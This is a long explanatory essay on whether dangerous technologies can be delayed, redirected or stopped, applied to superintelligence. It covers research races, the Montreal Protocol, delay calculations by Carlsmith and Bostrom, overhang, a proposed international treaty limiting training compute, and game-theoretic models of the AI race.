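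Science offers better data, because researchers compete to publish first and leave detailed records. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists using the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that holds models of proteins' three-dimensional shapes and objective measures of each one's quality. They began with a theoretical model in which a scientist decides whether to take on a project and how long to work on it before publishing. Waiting improves the result but increases the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects and do their worst work on them.

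The data supported this. Proteins that looked more important before their structures were solved drew more competition, and scientists solved those structures faster but at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the poor structures produced since the database began in 1971 up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

Hill and Stein checked whether the pattern arose only because important proteins are harder to model. They looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the pattern would have been just as strong in these scientists' work. It was weaker, which suggests that competition caused part of the effect. Clancy takes the finding as a sign that institutions can avoid the rush to produce inferior work by changing what they reward.

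Losing these races hurts scientists less than their hurry might suggest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein compared teams that had raced to determine the structure of the same protein. The losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, although they were 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal. Scientists evidently cut corners to avoid a fairly small loss. A government that fears conquest has a much stronger motive and may accept much larger risks.

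These scientists were all already using the same methods, so this is evidence about how people behave once they are competing, not about whether they adopt a technology. They are often responding to rivals they have never met. The evidence also suggests that the strength of the pressure depends on rules. Journals, universities and funders decide how much credit goes to whoever is first and could decide differently, whereas no comparable institution sets the rewards for winning a war.

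### When the pressure is weak

Competition forces everyone to adopt a technology only if it gives its users a large advantage. A technology that costs its owners about as much as it earns them puts no pressure on anyone else, and a group can hold out for a very long time against one that brings a small benefit. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to estimate the advantage in advance to avoid the circular reasoning that Drago complained of.

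The argument also requires a rival able and willing to exploit the advantage. European armies had better guns than the Japanese long before 1853, but they were on the other side of the world, and that distance protected Japan until steamships made the journey easier. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan had so much freedom because it was an island and hard to invade, and that it would have had far less on the steppes of Asia. Dafoe said Japan's choice could last only as long as the West chose to leave it alone.

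Some differences between the modern world and Tokugawa Japan strengthen the pressure to adopt new technology, while others may weaken it. Few countries are now as remote as Japan was, and news of a successful technology reaches everyone quickly. But Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal and that people share much more of a global culture than they did a century ago, which could weaken selection between societies. He still thinks the pressure exists, because politicians can win support for almost any reform by warning that an adversary is getting ahead.

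Competition forces adoption only if some rivals adopt, because otherwise nobody falls behind. Within Japan, the shogunate had enough power over the lords to stop them competing militarily, and firearms, which had transformed Japanese warfare in the sixteenth century, barely changed for the next two hundred years. The restraint broke down because of the American navy, which the shogunate could not control. A modern agreement to forgo a technology would need to include every state that could use it to coerce the others, as Perry's fleet coerced Japan.

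## The view that regulation can delay or redirect a technology but not stop it

Someone can accept most of what Dafoe says about competition and still think regulation is worthwhile, because a technology's timing and design can matter a great deal even if somebody is bound to build it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe advised people who want to shape history to focus their efforts where they will have a lasting effect, rather than where competition will counteract them equally.

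Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, takes a similar view of superintelligence. In a 2026 essay he supports serious efforts to restrain AI and thinks a large coalition of governments could hold it back for at least a few years. He doubts they could do so for decades, partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. He cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith says progress would probably slow during a pause, so catching up could take longer. He thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, but he expects that nobody will have that choice, because any restraint will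 be too imperfect to last.

### Changing the order

Differential technological development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that safer or protective ones come first. Dafoe describes three types of these technologies. One is a safety feature, such as the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car instead of decades after it. Another is a countermeasure, such as a vaccine that is ready before the disease spreads. The third is a substitute, as wind or solar power would have been if it had become cheaper than fossil fuels before countries built their economies around coal and oil.

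This approach avoids much of the problem of competition, because nobody has to give up an advantage for a seat belt or a vaccine to arrive sooner. But Dafoe has two doubts about it. First, it requires finding two viable paths, and knowing the next viable step in a technology can make someone so much money that other people are probably already working on it. Second, it requires foreseeing where each path leads, including the later technologies that will grow out of it, and people are bad at this.

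Dafoe illustrates the first difficulty with a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI helped develop it, and it turned out to be essential for making chatbots useful. Companies would therefore have wanted it anyway, and Dafoe suggests it might have arrived about two years later without those researchers. He still thinks safety research is a very good bet, but he would direct it to problems the market will not solve in time.

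### Acting before the harm is known

Governments face a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, when they try to choose between designs. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, technological momentum has made the technology hard to change.

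*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives two examples. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. After the Second World War, engineers could build nuclear reactors that used either heavy or ordinary ("light") water. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer, but the light-water design was chosen for submarines. Private companies then invested in it for power stations, and the other designs fell behind.

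Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate stories like these, and that the winning design often won because it was better or cheaper. Wiblin suggested as a compromise that early investment might have brought practical electric cars five or ten years sooner, but not in the 1920s. If they are right, a government that intervenes early will usually change the timing by some years but not the eventual outcome.

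The dilemma also applies to AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper presented at a workshop on AI governance, examines which events could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they decide to.

### How a rule redirects research

In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu developed this idea from 1998 under the name directed technical change, adding that inventors also favor technologies with larger markets. A tax or ban on one design shrinks its market, which makes research on a competing design relatively more profitable. In 2012 Acemoglu and three co-authors applied this to pollution. They showed in a model that if clean and dirty technologies are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can be enough, because firms will keep choosing the clean technology once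 research has made it better.

Gans uses a model to compare how well different rules redirect research. A fixed number of scientists choose between two designs. Either design may turn out to be harmful, and people learn this mainly through use. If the government bans the use of one design, research on it is no longer profitable and all the scientists move to the other. If both designs prove harmful and the government bans both, research stops. In this model, a ban therefore redirects research only if a permitted alternative remains.

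Gans nevertheless finds that a tax on harm does at least as well as a ban. Suppose each advance in a design adds 10 units of benefit, and using the design does 15 units of harm. After one advance it does more harm than good, but after two it is worth having. A ban prevents the second advance, whereas a tax of 15 discourages people from using the early version and still rewards scientists for improving it. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because the risk of paying damages makes firms careful about designs whose harm is still uncertain. A ban on research alone does worst, because people keep using the harmful version that already exists.

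The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If the harm in this example were above 20, even the improved design would not be worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for prohibition becomes stronger. The model also has only one government, so nobody can move the research abroad.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-documented case of redirection is that of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in 1928 to replace poisonous or flammable coolants. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and their use spread to air conditioning, foam, spray cans and the cleaning of microchips. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

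The early response was limited. The United States banned CFC spray cans by 1978, which was easy because pump sprays did the same job. In 1980 its environmental regulator proposed a freeze on other uses, but industry blocked it. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that some manufacturers started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they saw little sign that governments would make anyone buy them.

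The 1987 Montreal Protocol required high-income countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and covered more chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country could gain little by refusing to join. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade. Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, credit the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

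A common and partly correct explanation for the treaty's success is that industry already had substitutes. The best candidates were molecules similar to CFCs, with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had known about such molecules for decades, and factories already made HCFC-22 in large quantities. But for most of the others, firms still had to learn how to produce them cheaply, whether they were toxic, and how to redesign equipment to use them.

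Dugoua tested whether the protocol caused this work by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. There were few before 1987 and many more afterwards. Patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to a group of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of those chemicals, chosen to match the substitutes' earlier trend, and gives smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, which suggests that firms had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would have rushed to patent those immediately.

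The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the two methods give different results. The list of molecules may also favour those that were already attracting research, since 12 of the 14 come from a report published in December 1988, after the protocol. New chemicals were only part of the solution. C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (2015) attributes up to 85% of the replacement of ozone-depleting substances to recycling, lower emissions and alternatives that did not use a similar chemical.

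Even so, the case qualifies the claim by Barnett and colleagues that governments can restrain a technology when a good substitute exists. In 1987, firms had not yet developed substitutes for many uses but expected to be able to, and the treaty gave them a reason to try. Dugoua argues that their research then lowered the expected cost of further cuts, which made it easier for governments to agree on a full ban.

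The CFC story also supports Dafoe's doubt about foresight. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2015 C2ES was discussing how to replace them too.

### Solar power

Governments can also redirect a technology by paying for the alternative. Engineers at Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades solar electricity was too expensive for most uses except on satellites and in remote places. From 2000, Germany guaranteed people who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and other countries introduced their own subsidies. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them. By the 2020s solar was one of the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world.

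Once solar power was cheap, competition helped it spread, because a country that refused it would pay more for electricity. By subsidizing a technology, a government can therefore benefit from the same competition that defeats many bans. But a subsidy does not remove the older technology. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024, whereas CFCs almost disappeared because governments banned them as well as encouraging substitutes.

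### What a delay is worth

If a dangerous technology will come anyway, delaying it is useful only if people can do something with the time. For superintelligence, the main hope is that researchers will learn to make it safer. During the delay, people go without its benefits, which could include cures for most diseases and protection against other catastrophes.

Suppose launching superintelligence now has a probability *r* of killing everyone, a person's yearly risk of dying from something else is *m*, and a year of safety research would lower *r* by *d*. If a successful launch removes the other risks, the person's chance of surviving is 1 − *r* with an immediate launch and (1 − *m*)(1 − *r* + *d*) with a launch a year later. Waiting is better if *d* exceeds roughly *m*(1 − *r*).

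Carlsmith uses two values for the background risk. The first is the share of people who die each year, about 60 million out of 8 billion, or 0.75%. The second is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, which he assumes is 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

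Carlsmith's reasoning also counts against some supporters of a pause. If the risk from AI were only 1%, a pause could do little to reduce it, and a long delay would soon do more harm than good. For the same reason, he objects to keeping a pause in place until somebody can prove that AI is safe.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for shorter delays. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. On those figures alone, launching it immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone.

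That comparison leaves out the option of waiting, which Bostrom adds in later models. In these, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, since they can then study the system itself. His policy of "swift to harbor, slow to berth" would therefore often mean moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

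Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree partly about the background risk of death. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which is one divided by the 40 years people have left on average, and Carlsmith thinks this is too high. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay must reduce it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile on Bostrom's figure, but only about 0.6 on Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a delay of a few years, because the world's population is fairly young. Over several decades, the death rate among people now alive will rise, and Bostrom's average becomes more reasonable.

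They also differ about whose interests count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, while Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral omission. If future generations matter most, the relevant background risk is closer to 0.1%, and a much smaller improvement in safety justifies another year of delay. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse its moral standpoint all things considered, but wanted to know what it implied.

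Both men can therefore support a delay of a few years. Neither has a measurement of how much a year of research would reduce the risk, although the answer depends on that more than on anything else.

### The overhang objection

These calculations assume that a delay gives people more time at the stage when they need it. Critics of a pause reply that the potential for progress might just build up in the meantime, which is called an overhang. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on improving AI. Chips would keep getting better during the ban, so when it ended, developers could immediately train much larger systems. AI might then jump to roughly where it would have been without the ban, and people would have lost the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

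Heninger looked for examples in other technologies and found none. That is reassuring, but AI may be unusual. A reader of the AI Impacts blog pointed out that most technologies improve through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that if each generation of chips were four times better than the last, three generations during a three-year pause would let developers buy 64 times as much computing power for the same money.

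*Against “argument from overhang risk”* itself replies that a pause would hold back more than one input. Investors would put less money into AI infrastructure, fewer people would enter the field, and research would slow. The estimate of 64 also assumes that chip-makers would improve their products as quickly after losing some of their most eager customers. A full jump back to the old trend therefore seems unlikely after a long pause, but a partial one is plausible, especially after a short pause that everyone expects to end.

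Even if progress caught up completely after a pause, superintelligence would arrive no earlier than if nobody had paused. The damage would come from the speed of the change. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better it is to spread two years of progress over two years than to have it all at once at the end. The answer depends on what people do with the time. Safety researchers who need to study advanced systems would learn less during a complete halt, while legislators could use the halt to write rules before the jump.

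Carlsmith's proposal would reduce the problem by replacing one long pause with a series of limits. Developers could move to each new level of capability only after showing that the previous one was safe enough, and governments could tighten the limits on computing power as algorithms improved. The restrictions would not all end on one date, but governments would have to maintain the system for as long as they wanted the delay to last.

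## The view that a technology can be stopped if enough governments want it stopped

If developers can pass each limit in turn, they still reach superintelligence in the end. Some people want governments to stop anyone from building it, for decades if necessary. The computer scientist Bill Joy took a similar position on several emerging technologies, including AI, in a famous 2000 essay. As Maas recounts on Verfassungsblog, Joy did not think people could shield themselves from the dangers and concluded that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment".

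In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote that most people who worried about AI had spent about fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence. They then dismissed the option of not building one because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace saw this as a double standard, because her colleagues took on enormous technical problems with enthusiasm but gave up on the political one almost without thinking about it. She was not sure that any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise, and she expected any delay to end eventually. But she noted that regulation and public distaste often hold things back for much longer than the year or two that pessimists allow.

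### Technologies the world already does without

Grace starts from the claim that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could. Nobody builds a machine that only hurts its owner, because nobody would gain from it. If superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, including its builders, it belongs with those useless machines, and no economic force makes it inevitable. This argument works only if the people deciding whether to build it agree that it is this dangerous.

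Grace therefore turns to technologies that people do want. She lists about ten areas where she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed progress or adoption, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. Cloning interests her most because many countries avoid it without an agreement to do so.

She also thinks that economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If such a valuable drug was delayed by eleven years when no regulator was holding it back, a deliberate obstacle might delay a technology for much longer.

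Grace also does not think that restraint always requires a treaty. Even people who find Victorian clothes more attractive than modern ones almost never wear them in the street, because it would seem odd. Governments with similar interests can arrive at similar rules separately. Regulators may not even need to understand a technology well, since obstructing something takes much less knowledge than making it work.

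Her list is better evidence for delay than for prevention. It includes a roughly three-decade ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, but also the Covid vaccine trials, which took months. It also includes fracking, which some places banned but which helped make the United States the world's largest producer of oil and gas.

### What a list of cases can prove

Maas tries more systematically to show that restraint is common, with about 160 candidate cases. Maas argues that governments and inventors have held back more often than their rational interests would predict, and more often than people expected at the time, when many of the technologies looked inevitable.

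Some of the cases do not involve restraint. The Verfassungsblog essay gives six kinds of reason for long delays in development, and only one is deliberate government policy. Its example of such a policy is a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts. In another example, weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it. Maas also says that the United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles did go into orbit in 1963, and they worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

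Readers of Maas's work have argued about the electric car, which in the 1900s had about the same share of the American market as the petrol car. Maas attributes its decline to culture, arguing that drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One critic found this deeply implausible and blamed poor batteries, pointing out that the energy batteries can store per unit of weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and did not need cranking by hand. This reader added that if buyers had cared more about pollution, investors might have paid for better batteries.

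The critic is probably right about the main cause, although figures that begin in 1990 cannot show what more investment would have achieved by 1920. Either way, no government decided that people should do without electric cars. The case shows that a promising technology can lose for a long time, but not that regulation can stop one.

Without a list of failed attempts, the success rate could be almost anything. Suppose 40 of the 160 hold up under investigation. If governments tried and failed to restrain 40 other technologies, their success rate was one in two. If they failed with 400, it was one in eleven.

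As Maas notes, people remember failures of arms control better than projects that nobody built, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. But a researcher who sets out to collect examples of restraint will tend to overestimate how common it was. A fairer test would start from a complete set of proposals, such as every new weapon that one defence ministry considered in a given decade, and find out what happened to each and why.

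A success rate may still be a poor guide to AI. Maas finds that countries or companies were more likely to hold back on their own when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and that these conditions are absent or weaker in AI.

### Whether people believe in the danger

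Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they argue that societies are already very good at impeding technology, and in fact too good at it. They think the American drug regulator causes more deaths by delaying good medicines than it prevents by blocking bad ones, that zoning rules make housing too expensive, and that the United States essentially destroyed its own nuclear industry. Every American state even requires hairdressers to pass an exam. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be tragic and absurd to impede medicine, housing and energy but not a technology that would kill everyone.

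Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the obstacle to stopping AI is ignorance of the danger. People fear nuclear power because they associate it with bombs that destroyed cities, but they associate AI with helpful chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that governments would act on a large scale if they understood the threat. Carlsmith repeats their comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

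These examples show that governments can make large sacrifices and obstruct industries at home. They are weaker evidence that rival governments would hold back together. Ohio's licensing of hairdressers gives foreign governments little advantage, and the Allies acted to defeat an enemy rather than to reach an agreement with one.

Belief in the danger may also not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, and Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, yet both run companies that build it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that neither man has accepted their claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, and that someone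 who puts the chance at 25% may still think the potential gains justify the risk.

### Inevitability as a self-fulfilling belief

According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has also indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him. If several people reason this way, each adds to the race that the others consider unavoidable.

Grace comes close to saying that people help make a technology inevitable by believing it is. She complains of a "can't do attitude" among people who look for reasons why slowing AI must fail, and observes that people keep thinking in terms of a race even when the real incentives do not create one. She calls this a mental shortcut that "could really kill us". She says people also assume that China would never cooperate, without considering that China could propose a mutual slowdown itself. She wrote to about a thousand machine-learning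 researchers in Asia for a survey, and the hundred or so who answered seemed much like researchers in the United States.

Carlsmith makes the claim explicitly. If two governments would each prefer to go slowly as long as the other did, their expectations of each other decide the outcome. If one government announces that its rival is bound to race, and races for that reason, it gives the rival a reason to race too. Expectations can also prevent negotiations from starting, because few politicians will spend years on a treaty that everybody says will fail.

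Carlsmith accepts that a government that does not believe in the danger may race whatever it expects others to do, in which case more optimism elsewhere would not stop it. A pessimistic prediction can also be correct. Musk's explanation is convenient for someone who wanted to build AI anyway, so it is weak evidence that he would have stayed out if he had expected others to. The argument is therefore a good reason to find out whether a rival would cooperate before assuming that it will not.

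### The proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted the most detailed plan for a worldwide halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country.

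The members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how to predict, before training a system, what it will be able to do, so the limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Activity | Scale | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
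| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Any other training | More than 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Any training | Less than 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Owning AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Owners must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban would have covered some models that companies were already training in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not build new ones on that scale. The limit on chips would reinforce the limit on training, because breaking the ban with a small unmonitored cluster would be very slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴.

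Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They admit this is normally a bad idea, but they would do it because better training methods would undermine the limits. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and people could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore prohibits work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI and on better AI chips, as well as teaching or publishing that work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

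Members would have 120 days to find their large clusters and move them into declared facilities. A technical body would track the chips and keep a list of permitted training methods, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. Both countries would also use their own intelligence services, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft specifies what governments would have to track, though whether they could keep track of the chips and the knowledge is a separate question.

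A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could take these actions against countries outside the treaty as well as against each other. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

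The procedure has a serious gap because either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Executive Council would at first consist only of these two countries, and it could order an inspection of a suspicious site only if both agreed. If one refused, the other would have to rely on its spies and, if they found something, on sanctions or force.

Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it when it was written, partly because the AI models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. The draft becomes less adequate with each more capable generation of models, because a limit on training does little about a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest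 that the United States and China begin with hotlines and exchanges of information.

### The costs of a worldwide halt

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees with most of Grace's arguments but is hesitant about her conclusion. He thinks technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success, so he has a very strong presumption against stopping almost any technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to share much of this presumption, given their complaints about drug regulation and nuclear power. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they reply that a ban could be narrow. People would keep their chatbots and self-driving cars, researchers could develop medical AI under supervision, and a society that wanted faster progress could build more nuclear power stations. Scher and colleagues accept, however, that the limits on research might have to be fairly broad within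 the field of AI. Carlsmith suspects that specialised tools would replace less of what general AI could offer than supporters of a halt hope.

The drawbacks of a halt grow with its length, and its strongest advocates want a long one. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think today's researchers are clever enough to make superintelligence safe. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, apply them to people and then wait for those people to do the research. He doubts that a halt could last that long.

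Carlsmith is more worried that an international halt would concentrate power. A national regulator can approve a product without owning it, as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft without building any. No neutral body exists to do this for rival states, so he fears that a halt would push AI development into a single project or leave one dominant country to enforce the rules. Checking that nobody was secretly working on better training methods could also require frightening levels of surveillance.

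Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build an obedient superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest limiting the authorities' powers and making their work more transparent. Carlsmith adds that governments could divide oversight among independent bodies whose powers expire on set dates. The draft treaty does little of this. It has no expiry date, and its two-member council could amend it for all other countries without their consent. That arrangement may be realistic, since no halt would work without the United States and China, but it supports Carlsmith's worry.

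Carlsmith's other main concern is that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, either by restraining their own companies while others carried on or by joining a halt that gave the others time to catch up. Approving further progress would also be difficult, because international inspectors would need to know how a new American system worked to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach China. A treaty that simply stopped everyone would avoid most of this problem, but it would leave countries without an agreed way to start again.

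Some supporters of a halt dismiss the concern about losing the American lead because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone whoever builds it. Carlsmith thinks they dismiss it too quickly, since somebody might manage to control the technology, and permanent authoritarian rule would also be a disaster. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the lead as a drawback of their treaty but accept it because they think a race would be worse.

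## Whether rivals in a race have reason to hold back

Whether the United States and China would keep a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted depends partly on what each could gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two simple models of this choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides break the treaty even if they trust each other, while in the stag hunt, trust is enough to make them keep it.

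### Two games

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by betraying him. Both therefore betray, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

Grace describes an arms race in the same terms. Suppose weapons cost 1 unit to build, and a side that has them can take 10 units from a rival that doesn't. A side that builds alone gains 9. If both build, neither can take anything, and each has wasted 1 unit. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built.

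In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter should go after the stag if they expect help and the hare if they don't. If both make the same choice, neither gains by changing it alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.

Grace turns the arms race into a stag hunt by adding a 50% chance that building the weapon destroys everyone, a loss of 10 units for each side. A side that builds alone now loses 1 unit on average, because its equal chances of gaining and losing 10 units cancel out and it still has to pay for the weapon. It should therefore hold back if its rival does. But if the rival builds, a side that holds back loses 10 units for certain, while one that also builds loses only 6 on average.

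With the same costs and prizes, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, a side should refuse to build even if its rival goes ahead.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. Suppose a catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as victory would be good, compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The race is then a stag hunt if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

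The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In their model, two evenly matched countries each choose whether to speed up by neglecting safety, which harms both. Suppose being first is worth 100 units more than being second, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Its expected gain is then 30 units, before subtracting the harm. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm to each country is below 30 units and a stag hunt if it is above.

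A larger prize therefore seems to make restraint harder, but it may also make racing more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it makes war between great powers more likely. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, because you trust your own developers more. If neither country rushes, the chance is 10%.

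Turning these figures into a game also requires a value for each world in which people survive. As an illustration, suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, a world led by your country is worth 1, a world led by your rival is worth 0.2, and a world in which the two of you share power is worth *s*. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your rival sees the race the same way, with the roles reversed.

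| Value to you | Your rival waits | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.9*s* | 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.29 |

If you rush while your rival waits, you have a 50% chance of a world worth 1, so the expected value is 0.5. If you wait while your rival rushes, you have a 40% chance of a world worth 0.2, so the expected value is 0.08. If you both rush, the expected value is the average of those two, 0.29. If you both wait, you have a 90% chance of the shared world.

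If its rival rushes, a country does better to rush too, since rushing is then worth 0.29 and waiting only 0.08. If its rival waits, the better choice depends on *s*, how much the country likes the shared world. When *s* is above about 0.56, waiting together is worth more than the 0.5 from rushing alone, so the country does better to wait, and the game is a stag hunt. When *s* is between about 0.32 and 0.56, both countries prefer a joint halt to a race, but each would do better by cheating, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When *s* is below about 0.32, neither country wants a joint halt, even though the race is more than five times as likely to kill everyone.

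A shared world exactly halfway between the two countries' victories would be worth 0.6, barely enough to make the game a stag hunt. These values are invented, but the results show that two governments could agree on all of Carlsmith's probabilities and still disagree about whether to stop.

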